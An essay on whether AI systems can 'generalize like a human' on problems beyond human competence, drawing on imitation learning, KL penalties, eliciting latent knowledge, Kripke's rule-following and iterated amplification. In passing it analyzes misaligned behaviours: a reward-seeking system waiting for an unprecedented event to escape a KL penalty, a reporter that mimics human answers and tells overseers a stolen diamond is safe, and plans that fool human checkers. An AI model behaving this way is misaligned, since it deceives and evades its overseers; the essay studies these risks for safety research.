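# Whether superhuman competence leaves any human behavior to generalize like

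## What it means for a system to generalize like a human

A machine learning system learns from examples and then has to handle cases that were not among them. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer et al., 2024) follows common usage in defining generalization as the transfer of knowledge or skills from specific instances to new contexts. A system generalizes like a human if it responds to new inputs as a human would. Some proposals for making AI safe rely on this property, since people know more about how other people behave than about how machines do. These proposals run into difficulty with problems that no person can solve, because it is unclear what "as a human would" means there, or whether it means anything.

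### Imitation and unfamiliar inputs

The most direct way to get humanlike behavior is imitation learning, which trains a system to reproduce the responses humans gave to the same inputs. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) describe the usual set-up in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*. An expert supplies a record of situations and what the expert did in each, and the system fits a policy to that record. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. They add that the method is not generally meant to outperform the expert. Imitation is also more common than the name suggests. Christiano (2016) pointed out in *How common is imitation?* that object recognition systems copy human labelers and translation systems copy human translators.

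Suppose a company records people driving and trains a system to steer and brake as they did. The situations in the record, and how often each kind occurs, make up the training distribution. An input unlike anything in the record is out-of-distribution, such as a flooded street if no recorded driver went through one. A new street that resembles the recorded ones usually causes no trouble. Ilievski and colleagues note that no guarantees exist in the general case for out-of-distribution inputs, because the main mathematical theories of generalization assume that new data resemble the training data. The system can also cause such situations itself, since a small steering error can put the car where no recorded driver ever was, which makes another error more likely.

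*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compares driving systems in simulation. Some learned by self-play, practicing in traffic made up of copies of themselves, with a reward of +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. Self-play needs no human driving data, but it can produce what the researchers call "alien" driving, because this reward does not penalize reaching the destination in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. In tests against replayed human traffic, self-play alone caused a collision in 2.1% of scenarios. Imitation alone did so in 12.5% after training on 30 minutes of human driving data and in 1.6% after 52 days. Self-play with a penalty for departing from the 30-minute imitation system did so in about 0.7%. The replayed cars could not react to the system being tested,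 so these results only approximate performance in real traffic. The researchers measured how human the driving looked separately, because a car can arrive safely without driving like a person.

### Measuring the distance from a human

The penalty in that study is a KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q over the same set of actions a, it is

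KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₐ P(a) · log( P(a) / Q(a) )

The divergence of P from Q is the average logarithm of how many times as likely each action is under P as under Q, weighted by how often P produces that action. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose that at a yellow light people brake 80% of the time and drive on 20% of the time, while a system does each half of the time. With the system as P and people as Q, the divergence is about 0.22, using natural logarithms. If the system also reverses once in a hundred cases and people never do, the divergence is infinite.

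The order of the two distributions matters. Cornelisse and colleagues put the human imitation first, so their system is penalized heavily for ruling out things that people do. The opposite order is more natural for safety, because it penalizes the system for doing things that people hardly ever do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines this version in systems that pursue a reward while a KL penalty keeps them close to a trusted policy.

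### Why anyone wants a humanlike system

*Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital from Christiano's AI control blog, describes a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do and does the same. The safety case is that such an agent seems never to do anything the user would not do. It will not try to take over the world, for example, unless the user would have done so in its place. Christiano considers this approach more sensible than it first appears, but rejects it for a reason that does not depend on superhuman ability. Machines and people are good at different things, so a machine often cannot copy a person exactly, and its closest copy may be a bad one.

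His example is a person who stacks blocks. The person succeeds in about three seconds 95% of the time, and the pile collapses the other 5%. A robot can fail in almost exactly the same way, but it takes ten seconds to succeed. If the divergence is computed with the robot's distribution first, any slow success makes it infinite, because the person never stacks slowly. A robot that fails every time has a divergence of log(1/0.05), or about 3.0, so it is the best imitator by this measure, although the user would prefer a robot that succeeds slowly.

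A further problem is that nobody has the person's true probabilities, so designers have only a model's estimates. Suppose a person would never take a certain action, but the model is unsure and gives it a probability of half a percent. A system that matches the model perfectly is at zero distance from the model but infinitely far from the person. Cohen and colleagues argue that such gaps are unavoidable in unfamiliar situations. An imitator that handles its uncertainty properly has seen too little there to rule much out, so it must leave some probability on actions the person would never take, and a system pursuing reward can exploit that.

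*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) had already described an imitator that hands such cases back to the demonstrator, the person it copies. The imitator keeps several plausible models of the demonstrator, gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns, and lets the demonstrator choose with the remaining probability. The paper proves an upper bound on the probability, under the imitator, of any event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout. In its toy example, the demonstrator is a travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. Over 20 runs of 32,768 time steps, the imitator called on her about 487 times per run, and no client left. However, the protection is relative to the demonstrator, so handing over a problem she cannot solve yields an answer no better than hers.

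Humanlike systems are also attractive because people can predict what resembles them. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied what happens when the resemblance fails. They showed people how a language model had answered one question and asked whether this changed their expectations about another, collecting 18,972 judgments across 79 kinds of task. People extrapolated in consistent ways, much as they would from a colleague's answers, but the models did not always perform as expected. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a model that can do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus; a user who has seen it do the first will give it the second. When mistakes had serious consequences, the larger models of the time could do worse on the questions people would choose to give them, because a short interaction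 left people overconfident. Those models are now old, but the mechanism does not depend on them. Predictability does not strictly require humanlikeness, however, since a system could be odd in a way that users learn to anticipate.

Some people value humanlike reasoning for its own sake. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 150 people in the United States to choose between three hypothetical AI systems of equal accuracy. The first could not explain how it reached its output. The other two explained themselves accurately, but one reasoned in a way foreign to people and the other reasoned as a thoughtful, informed person would. A clear majority preferred the humanlike reasoner in 5 of 16 domains, including moral dilemmas, bail decisions and military targeting. Many did not care when the task was forecasting the weather or scheduling meetings. The study was a small pilot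 of stated preferences, and its assumption of equal accuracy is hard to apply to problems beyond human ability, where only foreign reasoning might work.

### What a comparison with humans compares

To call a system humanlike is to compare it with something that humans did or would do. Here, "human reference behavior" means the human responses to an input against which one could compare the system's response. In the driving study, it is the recorded paths of real cars. It is usually harder to specify, because experts and beginners respond differently, and so does the same person when tired. Keswani and colleagues describe AI that reasons as its users would "given sufficient time and information", but a user with sufficient time and information is already a little different from the actual user.

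It also matters which part of the human behavior we compare. The most obvious part is the answer, such as whether to brake or drive on, or whether to approve or refuse a request. Ilievski and colleagues hold that people and machines can work well together if their generalizations produce matching results, even if the processes behind them differ.

Others care about the reasoning steps. Two reasoners can agree on many answers but reach them differently. Researchers who model moral and allocation choices often assume that people add up weighted factors, but Keswani and colleagues report that many of the people they interviewed applied rules with thresholds. A model that adds up weighted factors may predict such a person's choices fairly well without reasoning as the person does. In 2023, the company Conjecture proposed cognitive emulation, in which a system copies the steps of human reasoning.

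The steps come from the person's motives and concepts, meaning what the person wanted and the categories in which they saw the situation. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish learning how an expert acts from learning why. Inverse reinforcement learning attempts the second by inferring a goal that would explain the expert's behavior, then training a system to pursue that goal, possibly better than the expert did. A system can also give the same answers as a person while using different concepts. For example, a neural network may label every cow in its training pictures correctly by relying on the green backgrounds, then fail to recognize a cow on a beach.

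The remaining candidate is style, the manner that an observer can recognize across many responses without judging any one of them. In the driving study, the system trained by self-play without human data almost always reached its destination, but it could drive aggressively and go through narrow gaps. The system with human data also reached its destination, but it waited at such gaps for other cars to pass, and only its driving would be familiar to other road users.

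### How people themselves generalize

All of this assumes that we know how humans generalize, so that a system can be compared with them. Psychologists know part of this. The review *How Can We Characterize Human Generalization* (Thalmann and Schulz, 2025) describes three mechanisms. People apply simple rules, such as assigning a face to family A if its nose is small. They also judge by similarity, comparing a new face with all the faces they have already met. And they use abstract rules that carry over to new material. For example, seven-month-old infants who have heard syllables in the pattern ABA recognize the same pattern in syllables they have never heard. People tend to start with a simple rule and shift toward similarity as they see the same examples again.

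People also make characteristic errors, mostly by assuming that a pattern is simpler than it is. They tend to approximate a quadratic relation between two quantities with a straight line. In one experiment that Thalmann and Schulz review, humans and rats learned to sort stimuli into categories that no simple rule about one or two features could separate. Both species learned the task equally well, but on new stimuli the humans' performance dropped substantially, while the rats did about as well as before. In a similar task, about a third of the human participants kept using a rule that plainly did not fit.

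A system that literally generalizes like a human should therefore draw the straight line too. Hardly anyone who asks for humanlike AI wants that. They want only part of the human pattern, and psychology does not establish which part is essential or fully describe the pattern. People differ in which features of a task they consider relevant, so two people can learn from the same examples and extend them differently. Thalmann and Schulz say that how people arrive at their guesses about relevance needs more study. Even on ordinary tasks, "what a human would do" may be a range of responses with no agreed rule behind it.

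### When the task is too hard for people

An input is beyond human competence if no human could respond to it well, unaided, within a normal working life. AI systems already operate beyond human competence in some domains. Cornelisse and colleagues list superhuman players of Go, chess, Stratego and the video game Dota 2, all trained without human data. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue on philosophical grounds that we should expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and also to make errors that few humans would make, sometimes in the same domain.

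By definition, such inputs have no good human answer. The dispute is over whether the other things one might compare (reasoning steps, motives and concepts, style) still exist there, and whether they are definite enough to copy. This question came up in a forum discussion of *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), a paper by Cohen and Hutter, two of the researchers behind the cautious imitator. They argue that an advanced imitator of humans would very likely not seize total control over humanity and then let it die out. They reason that no human has ever gained such control, and very few would accept extinction if they had it, so a system that did this would be a very poor imitation. A commenter objected that because no human has ever had this ability, there is "zero data" on what a person would do with it. Another participant agreed that this was true in a sense, but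 was still fairly confident that the vast majority of people would not want humanity to end. That reply relies on what people want, since nobody has ever been in a position to show what they would do.

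## The argument that no human behavior is left to copy

The exchange over Cohen and Hutter's paper was about one action that nobody has ever been able to take. The same objection applies to every input beyond human competence, and a little notation makes it precise.

### The argument step by step

Let X be the set of all inputs a system might receive, and X_H the inputs that people can handle. The human reference behavior is a function h that gives the probability of each human response to each input in X_H. A model f is the same kind of function, but it covers all of X. Developers train it on a sample from X_H and test it on other inputs from X_H. If f stays close to h on the test inputs, the model generalizes like a human there, though further tests could overturn this finding.

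None of this works outside X_H, where h has no value. Any function that agrees with h on X_H gets a perfect score, whatever values it takes elsewhere, and there are a great many such functions. With only ten inputs outside X_H and four possible responses to each, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576. Each of them extends human behavior, and no further data about people would show that one of them is the human extension. In premises, the argument runs:

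1. To call a response humanlike is to compare it with the human response to the same input.
2. For an input beyond human competence, there is no competent human response.
3. Where there is nothing to compare a response with, it is neither humanlike nor unhumanlike.
4. So if a system is safe on inputs beyond human competence, this cannot be because it is humanlike there.

According to this argument, a system's resemblance to people is no reason to expect it to behave well on problems that people can't solve. The argument is strong partly because it could be true even if the system copies people perfectly on everything they can do, and even if it stays safe on harder problems.

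Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, give an example of training that could generalize in two ways. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault by operating machinery in sequences too complicated for people to follow, and it predicts what the vault's camera will show. Its developers add a component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, and train it on cases simple enough for people to know the answer. One possible reporter, the "direct translator", translates what the system has worked out about the vault into human terms. Another, the "human simulator", gives the answer a person would reach from watching the video. The two give identical answers on every training case. But if the diamond is gone and the camera still shows it in place, the translator answers no and the simulator answers yes.

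*A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes the same ambiguity in training an AI on questions that people can answer reliably. Answering honestly fits all the training data, and so does predicting what a human would answer. The post reports that many machine learning researchers who are optimistic about alignment expect sufficiently capable models to learn the honest rule. They may be right, but the human answers in the training data do not favor the honest rule.

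The boundary of X_H is also less clear than the notation suggests. *The Relativity of AGI (2026)* raises the same problem with the phrase "human-level intelligence". People differ in ability, education and access to tools, and there is no agreed limit on the time or resources they should have when we measure them. Someone with pencil and paper can do multiplications that almost nobody can do in their head. We can set a limit, such as unaided work within a normal working life, but we would be choosing it rather than discovering a fact about people.

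### Four kinds of unfamiliar input

Many inputs are new only because nobody happened to meet them. If no one has ever added two particular twelve-digit numbers, there is no record of a human response, but anyone who went to school could produce one. The philosopher W. V. Quine accepted such facts about what people would do, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine*. A glass that never falls is still fragile, because its physical structure would make it break if it did. In the same way, a person who never sees the two numbers is already disposed to add them in a certain way. (Saul Kripke's doubts about whether past additions fix even this belong in the discussion of the idealized human.)

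The argument therefore fails on such inputs, since they lie inside X_H and are missing only from the record. In an essay on Arbital, Christiano considers what it would mean for a user to be in the AI's situation, and suggests imagining that the user operates the AI by remote control, so that the user's outputs have the same format as the AI's. We can use this setup to find the missing human responses, for example by having a person control the AI on a flooded street.

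The problem is different when people do respond but get the answer wrong. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim imagines an AI system that can diagnose cancer on a scan where no human can see it. Radiologists would report that the scan is clear, so to be useful the system would have to report what no human would. Manheim adds that this system would score worse than one that missed the cancer if its developers graded it against human diagnoses. They might learn the truth a year later, once doctors could see the cancer, but only if someone went back to check.

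The vault with the faked video is another such case. The human simulator is literally humanlike, because it gives the answer that people would give. Christiano and colleagues point out that training may even favor it. If the people labeling the training cases ever make a mistake, the simulator reproduces the mistake and fits the data better than the honest reporter does. Premise 2 is true of such inputs only because it contains the word "competent". For these inputs, the argument shows that no human behavior is worth copying, but it doesn't show that none exists.

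Some inputs are too large for a person to take in. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, gets through about 1.2 billion words in a forty-year career. Suppose the input is ten billion words of hospital records, and the question is which of two treatments the longer-lived patients tended to receive. Nobody can read all these records, so nobody can give even a bad answer based on reading them. People could respond that it is too much to read, but they would say the same about any ten billion words, so their response carries no information about what the records contain.

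The argument is strongest for inputs this large. Remote control does not help, because the person at the controls would need more than eight careers to read the input. Christiano discusses the opposite case, in which the person can see things that the AI cannot. The AI can then still predict the person's behavior as well as its own sensors allow, but there is no equivalent solution when the AI has the additional inputs. People do analyze large collections of records with statistical software and teams of assistants, but the behavior is then that of people and their tools together, and it changes whenever the tools do.

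For some problems, people can check an answer but cannot find one. Mathematical proofs are the usual example, and Manheim thinks that for this reason we will probably notice when AI becomes superhuman at mathematics. Some human behavior remains for a system to aim at, because people can still accept or reject a proposed answer. But this only loosely constrains the answers a system gives. Mathematicians would accept a valid proof whether it took five pages or five hundred, even if it used a method that none of them would have thought of.

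People can also check only what they can see. The vault's owners cannot follow its machinery, but they can watch the predicted video and judge whether the diamond looks safe. If the system's plan replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, they will wrongly approve it, even though the problem seemed to have a checkable answer. A proof avoids this because everything that matters to its validity is on the page, which is true of few practical plans.

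### Five answers to one hard problem

Even for a single, precisely stated problem, "the humanlike answer" could mean several things. Suppose a system has to factor a 100-digit number that is the product of two 50-digit primes. An ordinary computer can do this within hours, but a person working by hand could not do it in a lifetime.

The most common honest human response is "I don't know". A system that gives this response does exactly what people do, but nobody needs such a system. A system could also copy human mistakes, such as declaring a number prime because none of a few dozen small primes divides it, but that would be even less useful than "I don't know".

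A system could instead give the two factors, which its users want but no unaided person would do. As a compromise, it could also try to give readable reasoning, in one of two forms. It could write out the multiplication of the two factors, which a patient person could check in a day or so because it takes 2,500 single-digit products. But the multiplication is not how the system found the factors. Or it could print a record of its search, which would be far too long to read even though each step would be simple arithmetic.

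The remaining candidate is what a person would say after working on the problem for a thousand years. That is about 32 billion seconds, so if she tested one divisor per second, starting with the smallest, she would not come close to a 50-digit factor. She would need to discover a much better method or build a machine. Whether she would do either or give up depends on what we assume about her.

For the number 35, all five candidates give 5 × 7. People know the answer, their typical answer is correct, the reasoning is short enough to read, and another thousand years would not change it. Developers therefore cannot use a record of people factoring small numbers to determine which rule a system has learned, or which rule they meant it to learn. The candidates can give different answers even for numbers well within human ability. Many people take 91 for a prime at first glance, although it is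 7 × 13, so a system that copies typical errors would differ from one that gives correct answers.

A further difficulty is that the thousand-year answer is the product of learning, and *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* argues that imitation cannot reproduce long learning. A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed after training, while a person's brain keeps changing. The paper considers a model trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks to read while it works. It predicts that the model could not build on the ideas in the books, because it would have to make sense of a whole web of unfamiliar concepts afresh each time it produced a word. A person could learn to build on those ideas in weeks or months.

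A critic in the comments replied that the model could write explanations to itself, and that reading them back might achieve much of what changing the weights would. Nobody has tested this. If the author is right, a frozen imitator stops near the ideas that people already have. Even if the critic is right and the imitator can go on learning, it might not reach the ideas a person would.

### A robot that imitates best by failing

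Developers might try to avoid choosing among these answers by telling the system to stay as close to human behavior as it can. Their measure of closeness then determines the answer, sometimes a bad one. For example, Christiano's block-stacking robot can only succeed slowly or fail, while the person it imitates stacks quickly 95% of the time and fails otherwise. If closeness is measured by the KL divergence with the robot's distribution first, the robot imitates the person best by always failing.

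Measuring how often the robot and the person do the same thing leads to the same result. They match only when both fail, which has a probability of 0.05 × (1 − s), where s is the share of trials in which the robot succeeds slowly. This is highest, at 5%, when the robot always fails. Putting the human distribution first does not help either. The person often stacks quickly and the robot never does, so KL(human ‖ robot) is infinite whether the robot always fails or always succeeds slowly. Yet this is the direction that imitation learning controls. Cohen and colleagues note that developers who train a model to imitate a trusted policy can typically expect the divergence to be small only when the trusted policy comes first.

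Christiano also claims that the failing robot is the hardest to tell from the person, but it is only tied for hardest. Suppose an observer sees one trial and has to guess who performed it, with the person and the robot equally likely. If the robot always fails, the best guesser is right 97.5% of the time. If the robot succeeds slowly 95% of the time and fails 5% of the time, the best guesser is again right 97.5% of the time, because they have to guess at random when they see a failure. By this measure a useful robot imitates the person as well as a useless one, so developers who relied on it would still have no reason to pick the useful one.

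Counting a slow success as close to a fast one could give the right ranking. If the difference between fast and slow success is 1 unit and the difference between success and a collapsed pile is 10, then turning the person's behavior into that of the always-failing robot takes a change of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 units. Turning it into that of the robot that succeeds slowly 95% of the time takes a change of only 0.95. However, these units come from the person's desire for a standing pile, not from the record of their behavior. Christiano concludes that what we really want from the robot is something the person never does. He thinks it sensible to fall back on maximizing some score, although he would like to avoid the problems this can bring.

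His follow-up essay on Arbital, *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, describes a fix called "meeting halfway", in which the human demonstrator looks for a way of doing the task that the machine can copy. With the blocks, the person would stack slowly, so that the robot had a good human example it could imitate.

The repair fails if we reverse the example and make the machine more capable than the person. Suppose that a mathematician works on a conjecture that is beyond her. She gives up 90% of the time and writes a flawed proof 10% of the time. A machine could find a valid proof with probability p and otherwise behave exactly as she does. If the machine's distribution comes first, the divergence is infinite for any p above zero. If hers comes first, it is −ln(1 − p), which is about 0.92 if p is 0.6 and zero only if p is zero. In both directions, the best imitation is a machine that never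 finds the proof. Unlike the robot, which could not match the person perfectly, this machine can match her perfectly, so any other behavior scores worse on this measure. She also cannot bring her behavior closer to the machine's, because she has no slower or simpler way to find a proof that is beyond her.

A theorem about the cautious imitator, the system that hands uncertain cases back to its demonstrator, has the same consequence. Cohen and colleagues wanted to formalize the promise that a system never does what its demonstrator would not do. They bound how far outcomes under the imitator can diverge from outcomes under the demonstrator. They say there may be events that only the demonstrator would cause, but none that only the imitator would. Finding a proof that the demonstrator could never find is an event that only the imitator would cause, so the guarantee excludes it along with the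 catastrophes. They remark that if an event has probability zero under the demonstrator's policy, there might be an arbitrarily good reason for that. But the demonstrator might also simply not know how to cause the event, and the probability alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

### Whether the argument proves too much

One could object that all generalization has this problem. Any finite record is compatible with many continuations, but nobody concludes from this that there is no right way to predict the next observation.

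The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the classic example. Choose some future time t. An object is "grue" if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, these observations confirm "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But the two hypotheses predict different colors for emeralds first examined after t. We can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition mentions a time, since someone whose basic words were "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need to mention a time to define "green".

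Hypotheses about a human demonstrator have grue-like rivals too, and Cohen and colleagues use them to prove that a KL penalty can fail in new situations. Any hypothesis about how the demonstrator behaves has a twin that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, and afterwards predicts that the human will do whatever earns the most reward. If the twin takes 100 more bits to write as a computer program, an ideal imitator that favors short programs gives it at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the original's weight. No data from before the event can reduce this share, because the two hypotheses make identical predictions until then. A reward-seeking system can therefore wait for the event and then act as the twin predicts, and its total divergence from the imitator will be about 100 bits, however long it continues.

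More training data helps very little. It rules out the twins that depend on events that have now occurred, but simple unprecedented events keep turning up. The researchers show that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

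But in all these examples there is a fact that the evidence does not yet settle. The emerald is green or blue, and someone can look at it. The demonstrator would or would not grab the reward after the event, and waiting for the event would show which. The argument about human competence concerns inputs for which no such fact exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine drew this distinction for beliefs. Sometimes we merely lack evidence of what a person believes. There is "no fact of the matter" only when no test of the person's behavior would have supplied any evidence and nothing in the person's nervous system settles the question.

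He treated claims about what would happen if things were different the same way. The claim that a glass would break if it fell is about the glass's actual structure. But if Caesar were in command of a modern war, one person might say that he would use nuclear weapons, and another that he would use catapults. Each claim sounds right if we hold certain things about Caesar fixed and let others vary, and no fact about the real Caesar determines which to hold fixed.

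What people would do with two new twelve-digit numbers, or what radiologists would say about a scan with an invisible cancer, is like the fragility of the glass. What a person would conclude from ten billion words of records, if she could take them in, is much more like Caesar's choice of weapons, because we would have to change her memory, reading speed or lifespan, and different changes could lead to different conclusions. Goodman's objection therefore does not defeat the argument, but it shows that the argument needs more than the observation that many functions fit the data, since that is equally true of inputs people can handle.

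Goodman's own solution excludes some bizarre extensions of human behavior, but it doesn't identify a single humanlike one. He held that we prefer "green" to "grue" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions. If the humanlike extension is the one that relies on entrenched human concepts, this excludes rules such as one that Christiano and colleagues mention in a footnote: answer correctly unless the year is 2022, and in that case say "banana". They expect realistic training methods to exclude such rules anyway. The rules that are hard to choose between all use ordinary concepts. People have long experience both of saying what is true and of saying what others would say, so entrenchment doesn't favor the direct translator over the human simulator. It also doesn't favor any one of the five answers to the factoring problem.

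A more promising reply is that a good imitator learns the process behind human responses as well as the responses themselves. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that a system trained to copy human decisions should recover something close to the planning that produced them. (The post presents this as a danger, because the system might then plan toward goals that its developers did not intend.) Such a process can produce a definite output even on inputs that no person has ever handled. But human planning uses only as much memory and search as a human can manage. On the hardest problems, the recovered process would either fail as people do or need more of both. Human behavior on easier problems does not determine how much more it would need, or what should stay the same as the process grows.

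Facts about real people still exclude a great many extensions of their behavior, even though they don't single one out. We cannot say whether the mathematician would find the factors in a thousand years, but we can be confident that she would not announce that an odd number is even. Bostrom argues in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* that, in an interesting sense, the indeterminacy of translation comes in degrees, and that the degree is probably not very high. The indeterminacy here may also be a matter of degree, and not very high. A defender of humanlike systems does not need the facts to pick out exactly one extension, provided that every system within the remaining range would be safe.

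## Defining the missing answer by an idealized human

A defender of humanlike systems can try to narrow this range by describing the person more fully. On this view, the human answer to a problem beyond human competence is the answer a person would give with more time, a better memory, copies of herself or other help. Idealizing the human in this way defines h outside X_H, so a response there can match or differ from the human answer. The mathematician with a thousand years to factor a number was one such idealized person, and her answer depended on what we assumed about her.

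Small idealizations cause few problems. When a student runs out of time in an exam, her teacher often knows what she would have written with ten more minutes, because ten minutes would hardly have changed her. It is less clear that anyone could know what she would have written with a thousand more years, or that there is even a fact about what she would have written.

### Kripke's adder

Philosophers have debated a very similar question since Saul Kripke published *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* in 1982. Kripke develops, without endorsing, an argument he found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. A skeptic asks what makes it true that a person means addition by "plus". Suppose she has never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defines another rule, quaddition, which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Everything she has done with "plus" fits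 both rules. If she now answers 125 to "68 plus 57", the skeptic replies that she may have meant quaddition all along, in which case she should have answered 5. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the skeptic does not dispute that 68 plus 57 is 125, but asks what fact about her determines which function she meant.

The obvious fact to cite is that she was disposed last year to answer 125 if anyone asked her for 68 plus 57. Kripke answers that a person's dispositions are finite as well. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. The skeptic can therefore describe a rule, "skaddition", that agrees with addition for all numbers she could add in her lifetime and gives 5 for the rest. In the earlier notation, her behavior on X_H fits both addition and skaddition, and she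 has no behavior outside X_H that could distinguish them.

One could reply that she would give the sum if she lived long enough and had a large enough brain. Kripke thinks this reply fails however we describe the improvement. If we describe it physically, as extra brain matter and a longer life, we have no idea what she would do. She might go insane, or begin to follow a rule like quaddition. If we suppose instead that she gains the means to carry out her intentions about large numbers, she will give the sum if she intended to add, but whether she did is what the skeptic was asking.

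Developers who want a system to answer as an enhanced person would have the same two options. They can specify only the enhancement, such as a memory a million times larger, but then nobody would know what the person would answer. Or they can also specify that she still reasons well, but then their own standard of good reasoning determines the answer and the person contributes little.

A person's mistakes are another problem. *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) gives the example of Smith, who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 to "19 + 19". If Smith's dispositions determine what she means, then she is correctly applying some function other than addition. An idealized Smith with unlimited time would still forget to carry.

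Even ordinary slips matter in a long calculation. Suppose a careful person gets one column in a thousand wrong and has enough time to add two numbers of a million digits each. She will make about 1,000 mistakes, and the probability that her sum is entirely correct is less than one in 10⁴³⁴. If she works out every column five times and keeps the majority answer, the probability rises to about 99%, as long as her slips are independent. This method doesn't assume the correct answer, since it only counts what she did most often. But it doesn't help Smith, who makes the same mistake all five times, because somebody has to recognize a systematic error before anyone can remove it.

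David Lewis thought the skeptic was easy to answer. To add is to go on in the same way when the numbers get large, and to quadd is to do something different. The person has no intention to do different things in different cases, so she intends to add. Paul Boghossian objects that he sees no notion of naturalness that would cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. Even if Lewis is right about addition, his answer is little help with factoring the 100-digit number. A person who finds the factors is going on as before, but so is a person who gives up, since she has always given up on numbers that were too hard.

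### Repeating a known procedure

A more modest idealization leaves the person as she is and imagines her repeating small steps she can already carry out. Simon Blackburn answered Kripke this way, holding that the answer a person would accept for huge numbers is the one she would reach by repeating her usual procedures often enough. He compared this to a glass that is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay before it got there. Boghossian replied that the glass wouldn't have to be altered to break there, whereas a person might need a brain the size of the universe to handle the largest numbers. With such a brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but we wouldn't conclude that she has the potential to become world champion.

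Other philosophers suggest that people do have the full disposition to add, but that their limits mask it, much as packing material keeps a fragile glass from breaking. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, argue that this cannot be right, because some of the limits, unlike packing material, are relatively permanent and belong to the person herself.

Warren (2018), in *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster*, offers a version that seems to need less enhancement. ("Kripkenstein" is a common nickname for Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein.) According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Warren relies on composite dispositions made up of simpler "singular" ones. In school addition, the singular dispositions could be to add two digits and a carry, write down a digit, and move one column to the left. Warren also requires that the person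 be clearheaded and that the ratio of her wrong answers to right ones tend toward zero as she answers more questions.

His critics reply that this does not settle what she means. She could be clearheaded and nearly always give the sum while meaning some quus-like function, and then those answers would be wrong by her own rule. Kripke also anticipated the attempt to explain adding by a simpler procedure. If she says that adding is combining two heaps of marbles and counting them, the skeptic asks how we know that she did not mean "quount" by "count", where quounting departs from counting in some unfamiliar case.

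These doubts matter less to a developer than to a philosopher of language. A developer does not have to know what a clerk means by "plus", only what answer to compare the system with. In school addition, each column presents two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are only 200 possible inputs to a step, and they are the same in the millionth column as in the first. We can test a clerk on all 200. Every step lies inside X_H even when the whole problem does not, and the steps together fix the answer. A succession of ordinary clerks could carry out the calculation on paper, without anyone having a larger brain. (Cognitive emulation also relies on familiar steps, but it wants the system itself to take them.)

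This reply also covers the comparison of two treatments in ten billion words of hospital records, which looked like the hardest case for the defender. A clerk can read one patient's record, note the treatment and length of survival, and add them to a tally. Other clerks can take over when she retires, and no step is harder than the ones before it. Clerks might disagree about how to classify some patients, but this would change the result only if the two treatments had nearly equal results. The reply would not cover the broader question of what the records teach us about medicine, because clerks could not answer it by keeping such a tally.

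The known procedure for factoring the 100-digit number is to try one divisor after another, and the person's answer again depends on the time limit we choose. If we stop her after a thousand years, she will answer "I don't know". If we allow unlimited time and an endless supply of successors, the answer will be the two factors.

In all these cases, the idealized human's answer is the correct one. A developer who asks for the answer that a tireless, careful clerk would give is asking for the right sum or the right factors. People make an important contribution by supplying the procedure, which settles what counts as a sum or a longer-lived patient. Once they have supplied it, any accurate calculator can produce the answer, and its resemblance to a person gives no further reason to trust it.

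A known procedure could in principle find even proofs that need ideas no human has had. A person could write out every possible string of symbols in order of length and check whether each is a valid proof of the conjecture. If a proof exists, she will eventually reach it. But with 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of just 100 characters, and she could find the proof without understanding it. The method also requires a mechanical test for success, and nobody can write such a test for a good constitution or a new theory of disease. For these, the idealized person would have to invent something, and repeating what people do now does not determine what she would invent.

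### A person with many helpers

Christiano proposed iterated amplification, which builds an idealized human in stages. A model first learns to imitate a person who answers questions in a short time, such as a day. The person then answers harder questions by dividing each into smaller ones, giving these to copies of the model, and combining the answers. A new model learns to imitate the combined answers, which should make it more capable than the old one. The person then works with copies of the new model, and the cycle repeats. If every imitation were perfect, the final model would answer as a person would at the top of a large tree of helpers, each with helpers of their own.

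The hospital records suit such a tree. If everyone above the bottom level passes work to ten helpers, and there are five levels of helpers below the person at the top, the tree has 111,111 people, 100,000 of them at the bottom. Each person at the bottom can read 120,000 words in a day, so together they can read twelve billion. Everyone above them adds up ten tallies, so nobody has to read more than a person can in a day.

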